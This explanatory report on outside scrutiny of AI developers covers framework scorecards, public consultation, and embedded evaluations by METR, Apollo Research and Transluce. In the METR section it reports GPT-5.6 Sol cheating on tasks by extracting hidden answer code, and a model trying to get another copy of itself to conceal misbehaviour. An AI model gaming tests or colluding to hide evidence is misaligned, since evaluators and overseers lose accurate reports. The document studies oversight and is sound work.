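| Outsiders vet or help design the tests of what a model can do | No developer above 25% |
| Outsiders repeat those tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify protections against theft of the model | Anthropic and OpenAI 25% |
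| Outsiders verify safeguards against misuse | OpenAI and G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| Outsiders vet the monitoring of whether safeguards still work | OpenAI 50%, Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind 10% |
| Outsiders repeat the stress tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders may report their findings without suppression | All twelve developers 0% |

The overall scores were also low. Anthropic led with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could improve considerably by adopting one another's commitments.

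The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. OpenAI, for example, had outside groups test GPT-5 extensively although its framework made such testing conditional. The scores also depend on what the raters chose to reward. Anthropic received 50 per cent for repeated stress tests because it committed to share evaluation materials publicly, which would let outsiders repeat the tests but does not ensure that anyone will. The zeros for non-interference are easier to interpret because a developer either promises to let outsiders report freely or does not.

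Anthropic's scores are for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, which it has since replaced. Version 3.4 weakens the pledge to consult outside experts, since the company will now only "usually" seek feedback on its risk reports from "trusted external parties". But version 3.4 is stronger on formal review, which it requires when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Reviewers may then publish criticism of the company's conduct as long as they protect confidential information. That promise would probably have earned more than zero in the 2025 scoring.

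After any outside feedback, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. Anthropic recommends a more demanding approach for the industry as a whole, and thinks it would probably be best if third parties determined which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

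### Asking the public about model behaviour

Developers have asked ordinary people about model behaviour more often than about catastrophic risk. In 2023, OpenAI began awarding grants for experiments in public input, and its Collective Alignment team grew out of that programme, OODA Loop reported. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators, describes an experiment the company ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model to follow it.

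They then compared this model with one trained on principles Anthropic had written. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on language and mathematics. The experiment showed that a developer could train a model on principles from the public without making it noticeably less capable. It had limited effect on Anthropic's products, although the company added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution.

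OpenAI's later work dealt more directly with the rules it was using. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people. A larger exercise followed in August, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on its roughly 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English but could explain their answers in their own languages.

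OpenAI showed each participant between five and twenty prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right answer, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices. They also scored OpenAI's criteria for judging the responses and added their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. The exercise gave them something concrete to judge, but OpenAI had already chosen which subjects and responses they would see.

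To compare the public's preferences with its rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, while most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Where a rule was vague, the model may have relied on what people tend to like and agreed with the participants for that reason. Also, if OpenAI counted agreement by comparing two responses at a time, the baseline is about 50 per cent, the rate at which a model ranking at random would have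 agreed with people.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign that someone was suicidal, which the automated method missed. But reading answers by hand would become impractical with many more participants.

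OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, considering the public's preferences along with safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes based on public input to the rules with the most authority, particularly those it sets for its whole platform.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rule on political content but declined to allow tailored political content. It deferred a change on erotica for adults, which participants had supported. OpenAI had reasons for caution on both subjects, because people who judge one conversation at a time can't easily see the danger of large-scale political persuasion, and participants had not considered how erotica might affect children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a model.

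OpenAI published its data, its method and some of the proposals it rejected, so outsiders can examine its interpretation. That is a much better record than a statement that the company consulted the public. The main gap is that OpenAI never showed participants its proposed changes. It knows how they ranked particular answers, but only infers that they would endorse the general rules it drew from those rankings. Asking even a hundred of them to comment on the proposals would have tested this inference at modest cost.

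OpenAI has continued the research with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that pairs disputed prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers. Scores based on these criteria predicted people's rankings of new answers and revealed differences between models in the GPT-5 family. Outsiders can use the dataset to check whether a model behaves as people prefer, but releasing it does not commit OpenAI to changing a model that fails.

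### A council's advice on adult content

Unlike a one-time survey, a standing advisory council can follow a subject and respond as a developer's plans change. OpenAI introduced one in October 2025, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Its members are researchers and other experts on how technology affects emotions and mental health. OpenAI asked them to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy AI use for people of all ages. It had already consulted many of them informally, for instance about parental controls.

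Within hours of the announcement, chief executive Sam Altman said on X that OpenAI would allow erotica for adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The new council therefore had no real chance to advise on the plan as a formal body before OpenAI announced it.

All eight council members later opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly gain access. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", but the company continued the work.

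OpenAI's own test results supported the warning about minors. At one point, its age check mistook about 12 per cent of underage users for adults. The company planned to limit the launch to text, without erotic images, voice or video, but it is not clear whether the council had any part in that decision.

In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said it wanted to focus on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI still intended to release the feature.

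The council's advice may have contributed to the delay, but it did not make OpenAI abandon the plan. The company ended up doing part of what its advisers wanted, though it did not give their objection as a reason. A faulty age check or a shortage of staff might have delayed the launch even if the council had never met. But the "internal concerns" may have included those of employees who were convinced by the council's arguments.

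OpenAI had also received conflicting advice from outside. Participants in its August survey supported erotica for adults, while the experts on its council opposed it. Both views were relevant, since the participants knew what they wanted from a chatbot and the experts knew more about what might go wrong. OpenAI had no published rule for weighing one against the other, so it could have cited outside support for either decision. A developer that consults several groups could reduce this problem by stating beforehand which questions each group will help settle.

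### What has changed since 2022

Groves and colleagues provide a baseline for judging these exercises. They conducted their interviews between September 2022 and January 2023, just as ChatGPT was becoming widely known. The practitioners they spoke to mostly thought public participation was a good thing, but few could describe much of it in their own companies. The researchers identified five barriers:

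- Participation was expensive. Many practitioners lacked the skills for long-term work with members of the public, and other research took priority.
- It was "atomised", meaning that individuals or teams ran separate projects and nobody had clear responsibility for the whole.
- Practitioners worried about exploiting participants, especially people from marginalised groups, to make the company look responsible.
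- Companies had little incentive to publish what they did, partly because they might give away commercially valuable methods.
- General-purpose AI had no clear context. People can discuss a specific product more easily than a model that might affect almost any part of life.

The result was a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. The interviewees all came from organisations in North America and Europe. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and many interviewees were already interested in the subject. That bias makes the finding more striking, because interested people should have been the most likely to know of successful projects.

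OpenAI's 2025 exercise shows that a company can overcome some of these barriers. OpenAI had a team responsible for the work and published the data, a step that some of the earlier interviewees would have considered commercially risky. It also dealt with the problem of context by using specific conversations. Participants ranked four answers to the same question, a much clearer task than the general public discussion of AI's benefits and harms that one interviewee had described. That discussion lacked focus, and the company did not find it useful.

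There is less evidence of change in who holds power. OpenAI's participants gave their preferences, and its employees decided how to interpret them and which changes to make. The company's council could object to adult content but could not stop it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is stronger, since in April 2026 the company gave it the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the trustees are a small part of Anthropic's own governance, and ordinary people have no comparable role.

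The later evidence also comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than many developers. It shows what a willing company can do, but it can't establish that participation has become normal across the industry.

### Experts and the people affected

Companies seeking "outside" views often turn to specialists they already know. Anthropic's policy refers to "trusted external parties with relevant expertise", and OpenAI had worked informally with many of its council's members before appointing them. There are good reasons to do this, since a developer has to be confident that its advisers will protect confidential drafts, and someone who understands the technology can give useful comments within days. But people unknown to the company are unlikely to be asked, however much its decisions affect them.

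Expertise is most useful for questions of fact. A virologist can tell a developer whether a threshold corresponds to a real obstacle in making a weapon, but has no special authority to say how much risk other people should have to accept.

Developers have already answered that question differently in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's figures are at least ten times as high for deaths and a hundred times as high for damage. Stelling and colleagues also report that OpenAI does not make clear what probability of severe harm it would accept, and that no developer in their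 study combined severity and probability in its definition of tolerable risk.

People do not need to understand how a model works to have a view on such figures. Someone might accept a one in a million yearly chance of a disaster in return for better medicine, but reject a one in a thousand chance. Anthropic's framework now requires the company to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is a judgement of the same kind. The company makes that judgement on behalf of people who may bear the risk without receiving much of the benefit.

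Consulting the public is difficult because most people find very small probabilities hard to compare, a quick survey may record little more than a first reaction, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. These problems are reasons to give participants time, clear information and a chance to question experts who disagree, as a citizens' jury does. They are not evidence that a company's executives are better placed to decide how much danger other people should accept.

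Public exercises can also leave out affected people. OpenAI's survey excluded anyone who could not read English, and its sample of about 1,000 people across 19 countries included few from most of them. The people most at risk from the adult content plan were teenagers who might get past the age check and users prone to emotional dependence. Researchers on the council spoke about these groups' interests, but a researcher who studies lonely teenagers may not know what those teenagers would say about the plan.

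Adding a few members of an affected group does not solve this if the company treats their presence as approval. Consultation can then become a way to end an argument. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that earlier participation at the company had reached the point of "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Two interviewees suggested looking at the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical devices, which requires companies to involve patients. A company can still choose patients likely to agree with it, but it has to answer to a regulator that can ask how it chose them.

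## Access and publication rights in embedded assessments

Outsiders who comment on a safety framework can judge what a developer promises, but they can't see whether its employees keep those promises. Embedded assessors work inside the company, so they have a chance to check. However, the developer still decides what they may see and, separately, what they may publish.

A developer can give outsiders broad access while restricting what they publish, or the reverse. An ordinary customer who tests a released model learns only how it answers, but can usually publish whatever she finds. At Anthropic in October 2026, METR read a large amount of unpublished material but could publish only part of it.

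### The limits of testing from outside

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided access to the model, a version without its safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

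OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. But it warned that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders who test a model before release cannot rule this out, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

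OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Both organisations understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 contain a similar power. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it supported the arrangement as a way of trying out methods. An informal understanding works well while both sides are on good terms, but the public most needs it when a report would seriously embarrass the company, and it is least dependable then.

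Most outside evaluators, like red-teamers, have worked with the released product, an early version, or a version without safeguards. Deeper access, to a model that the developer uses only internally, lets evaluators examine abilities that no customer has seen. Embedded access goes further by adding live systems, documents and staff, so evaluators can examine how the company uses and supervises its own models.

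Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded assessors get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. The developer should also grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the assessors. This standard is harder to evade than a list of documents, because the company fails to meet it if its own risk assessors can read a log that the outsiders can't.

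### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents, security controls and permissions for those agents, model alignment | All three at least |
| How do they gather information? | From infrastructure, staff and documents | From all of these, with access like that of comparable employees |
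| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Terms on access, security, independence and legal protection | Settle all of them in advance |
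| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A senior employee first, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

Most of these questions concern access and only one concerns publication, but restrictive publication terms can deprive the public of much of the benefit of good access. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read a report before publication and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The assessors would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, a plan for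 implementing them and periodic progress reports. These would give readers much of the dated record they need to judge whether the assessors had any influence.

Assessors who work on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, or uncover misconduct that damages the developer's reputation or leads to legal trouble. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer can supervise assessors, keep them away from unrelated work, vet them, restrict what they take out of the building and require cooling-off periods. They also argue that site visits can protect secrets better than remote tests do, because the developer physically controls the most sensitive systems. This weakens the case for refusing deep access on security grounds, but it doesn't address a company's worry about what the assessors will find.

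### The first assessments

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR has since stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring too.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for the evidence they examined. The incident was also so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

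The investigators were able to publish much of what they did see. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's report, describes it in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The report included an appendix on methods, but not the investigators' prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

### The September pledges

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He presented them as a way to check that developers follow the safety practices they describe. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, offering independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

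"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, since a company's accountants and its senior researchers see very different things. It also doesn't specify what an assessor may publish. Even employees with excellent access normally can't publish what they learn without permission, so an outsider treated exactly like an employee would be of little use to the public.

The principles that OpenAI published for its assessors on 22 September covered one aspect of publication. Constantin reports that they included time for the company to fix the problems found before a report appears. A delay makes sense when a report would help attackers exploit an unfixed weakness, but it needs a deadline, because a company that can keep asking for more time effectively has a veto over publication.

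### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. One of its stated aims was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

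METR's six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on company laptops. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, although METR is there by invitation.

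Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

These terms were a considerable improvement, but they did not apply to the review of misalignment risks that METR published five days later. Anthropic could still have vetoed that review. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that they had agreed to do it before the announcement and expected different terms in future.

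Good access and publication terms don't guarantee a good assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is a particular problem for embedded work because if only one team has seen a system, nobody else can tell whether a surprising result came from the system or from a mistake by the team.

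### The redacted assessment

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare them. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor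 of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close to two that estimate was. Finding this out required access to an internal document, because testing Claude from outside could not have revealed it, and publishing it took permission to describe the document.

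Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it had announced on 15 October, perhaps because the work began under earlier terms. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic did not let it share most of the underlying evidence, including most of what METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and to say whether its findings depended significantly on it. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

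Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason for redacting this report, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research may also show competitors how to do the same. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing that evidence could add to the danger METR was assessing. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers who can't see the passages can't tell how much each motive contributed.

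METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain. The omissions therefore matter more than they would if the facts had been clear-cut, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In Buck Shlegeris's terms, the assessment launders evidence, though METR went to unusual lengths to identify where it does so.

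Cotra argues that third-party investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks talk of "verifying" developers' claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify and the science of how people might lose control of AI is too new. Investigators should instead produce evidence and let other scientists interpret it. She gives several reasons:

- Developers could copy safety practices that work elsewhere. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about one another's work mostly from what is public.
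- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from going faster, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.
- Other people could evaluate the evaluators. If an assessor publishes only a verdict, a company can choose a friendly assessor and nobody will notice.

Anthropic's stated reason for redaction is more compatible than it seems with the hope that developers will learn from one another, because a company could publish how it supervises its AI agents without publishing how they speed up its research. METR's November assessment was mostly about the speed-up, so it was probably among the hardest cases for Cotra's principle. A published assessment of safeguards should be able to include more detail, except where it would help someone get around them.

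### OpenAI's pilots

When OpenAI announced its pilots with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November, it set out protocols for matters such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will study whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them or their successors. It will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If all six members work full time for the planned four months, the pilot will take roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with three for the March pilot at Anthropic.

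Transluce has the narrower task of reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but it plans to publish some.

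In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. The description is fair because the project's main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. Such work may do more for safety than a critical report would, but it gives the public less basis for judging OpenAI.

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, as announced in October, with the terms for Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI.

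| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number not given; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
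| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to speak openly | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Unclear |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
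| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they are justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce may say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Internal-only models | Unclear | Access to some unreleased models; publication terms unclear | Access to at least one, but no publication of results about it |
| Escalation | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; direct approach to the committee also possible |

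The restriction on publishing about internal-only models is serious because much of the argument for embedded assessment is that developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside has examined them. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model, but everything it publishes will be about models that customers already have. The public will learn nothing from the unpublished work, though OpenAI's researchers and directors may learn a great deal.

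Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't hide an unwelcome finding from the directors by redacting it. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and Transluce can't turn to the public if the committee ignores a finding about an internal-only model.

Transluce's terms on access fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research has similar rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls these "meta-transparency"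 rights and considers them essential.

Under a more unusual term, Apollo's staff can't publish what they learn from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that nobody reads a certain kind of alert at weekends, Apollo would have to find records that prove it or ask OpenAI for an attestation (a formal statement). If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

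The rule is reasonable in that engineers can be wrong and an offhand remark is not a company statement. But employees can often tell an assessor things that are missing from the records, and the rule gives OpenAI the most control over this kind of evidence.

### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the pilots because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he concluded that the pilots did not fulfil Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge of 12 September.

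Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a serious complaint from raising it.

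OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list and could get company statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing timely safety claims.

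Ahmad's point has some merit. A team checking whether a test detects deception may not need the company's chat messages, and a well-defined task is easier to finish in six weeks. But to define such a task, the developer has to know in advance which questions matter, and much of the value of embedded assessment comes from finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. The lack of a common standard is also a weak excuse, because Altman had promised "employee-like access" without waiting for one.

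The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet met that promise. Transluce says its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It also says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. If that assessment includes open contact with staff and publishable findings about internal models, the November terms will look like a cautious start rather than a retreat.

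Before the pilots were public, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, amid an accusation that researchers had shared information with METR. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

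Dealing with METR had thus been part of Korbak's job, but being a company contact does not give someone permission to share everything he knows. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality and could be entitled to do so even while it was retreating from its pledge. Evidence for the employees' concern about the pledge therefore does not settle the accusation against them, or vice versa.

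The dismissals may still affect future assessments, because employees who remember them will probably be careful about what they tell assessors, even approved ones. Written rules on what staff may share would reduce their fear of speaking and protect the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues include legal protections among the terms to settle in advance. Those protections would be more useful if they covered the employees who answer questions as well as the assessors.

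### How much a lack of bad news is worth

When a published assessment contains no serious criticism, readers can infer more or less from this depending on the combination of the assessors' access and their publication rights, as a simple calculation shows.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 70 have adequate safeguards and 30 do not. Before any assessment, the probability that a given developer's safeguards are adequate is therefore 70 per cent. If assessors detect inadequate safeguards 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, they will find problems at 18 of the 30 developers with inadequate safeguards and miss them at the other 12.

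Suppose 70 of 100 developers have adequate safeguards, and assessors reach adverse findings about 18 of the other 30. If assessors publish every adverse finding, 82 developers escape public criticism, and the probability that any one of them has adequate safeguards is 85 per cent, up from 70. If they publish only half, 91 developers escape criticism and the probability is 77 per cent. If they publish none, it stays at 70 per cent because readers cannot tell the developers apart.

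In general, if *d* is the share of problems that assessors detect and *p* is the share of adverse findings that they can publish, the probability after seeing no criticism is

0.7 / (1 − 0.3 × *d* × *p*).

Access mainly affects the detection rate, *d*, and publication rights determine *p*. Because the formula multiplies the two, a developer can't make up for very restrictive publication terms by granting more access. The next table shows what happens if better access raises *d* from 60 to 90 per cent.

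| Share of problems detected | All adverse findings public | Half public | None public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 77% | 70% |
| 90% | 96% | 81% | 70% |

Readers learn more from assessors who find 60 per cent of problems and publish all of them than from assessors who find 90 per cent and publish half of them. The developer, however, benefits from the higher detection rate whatever the assessors publish, because it can fix the problems they find. This helps explain why a developer might sincerely want deep assessments and still insist on controlling the reports.

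The figures are invented, and real assessors sometimes raise false alarms. Readers also rarely know what share of adverse findings reaches them. A cautious reader who suspects heavy redaction will put little trust in a clean report, even if the company removed nothing. A developer with good safeguards therefore has its own reason to limit its redaction rights.

Transluce can publish no results from its work on internal-only models, so the share *p* is zero for that work, and the absence of criticism should not reassure anyone about those models.

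### What disclosing a redaction recovers

Assessors who can't publish a finding may still be able to say that the developer removed something important. In the case where half of the 18 adverse findings reach the public, developers suppress the other nine. If developers made important redactions only to suppress adverse findings, a notice of redaction would appear in exactly those nine cases. The remaining 82 would have neither criticism nor a notice, and readers could again be 85 per cent confident in them. The notices would restore everything lost through suppression, at least for readers who only want to know whether the assessors found a problem.

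Developers also redact for good reasons, which makes a notice less informative. Suppose one in five of the other 82 developers removes an important passage to protect a legitimate secret. About 25 developers now have notices, and 14 of them have adequate safeguards. A reader who sees a notice should therefore lower the probability that the developer's safeguards are adequate from 70 to about 55 per cent. For a developer with neither criticism nor a notice, it is still 85 per cent. The right to disclose recovers part of the loss because readers can again trust the clean reports, but they can't tell which of the 25 developers are hiding a problem.

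If every report came with a notice, readers would be back at 77 per cent, as if the assessors had said nothing about redactions. A notice is informative only if developers don't routinely redact important material, which is one reason to prefer the narrow categories in Anthropic's October announcement to a right to redact any non-public information. Disclosure may also discourage unnecessary redactions, since a company that expects a public notice has to weigh the suspicion it will cause.

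METR's November assessment of Anthropic was better than these examples in that METR could state its conclusions about risk freely, so Anthropic did not use redaction to suppress an unfavourable verdict. The redactions did remove evidence that readers needed to check the verdict. Readers can learn from a notice that this evidence exists and that METR relied on it, but not whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

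Under the October arrangement, METR may also say whether it considers a redaction justified. If an assessor could reliably tell the nine suppressed findings from the 16 or so legitimate secrets, and publicly said which were which, readers would regain most of the information they lost because the notices were ambiguous. They would still have to rely on the assessor's judgement about passages they can't read, and on its willingness to call a redaction unjustified while it depends on the developer for access.

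## Independence of the people who are invited

An assessor with a contract that lets it criticise a developer may still hold back because it wants another invitation. Good terms on access and publication do not remove that pressure, so readers also need to know how independent the assessor is. Independence has several parts, and an assessor can have some without the others:

- selection: who chooses the assessor;
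- pay: who funds the work, and whether the money depends on the result;
- the question: who decides what the assessor examines;
- future access: who decides whether the assessor can come back;
- personal ties: whether the people doing the work have jobs, investments, friends or relatives at the developer or its competitors.

### How the parts come apart

The choice of assessors can bias a result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five competent assessors would put the chance of a serious failure at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 per cent. Their average is 6 per cent. A developer that knows their leanings can invite the most optimistic one and publish a figure of 1 per cent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to approve reviewers, which reduces this risk somewhat.

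A fixed fee removes only some of the financial pressure on an assessor. An assessor who accepts OpenAI's offer of payment regardless of the result will still be paid after reporting a serious flaw, but might not be hired again. Pay that depends on the result does not necessarily favour the developer, since a bug bounty pays people for finding flaws.

An unpaid assessor can still depend on the company it assesses. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, but it needs the company's approval for its staff and for any additional access. Transluce says OpenAI may screen its people for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce will also probably be writing up the pilot while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the details of the broader assessment planned for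 2027. This dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is not evidence that Transluce will soften its report.

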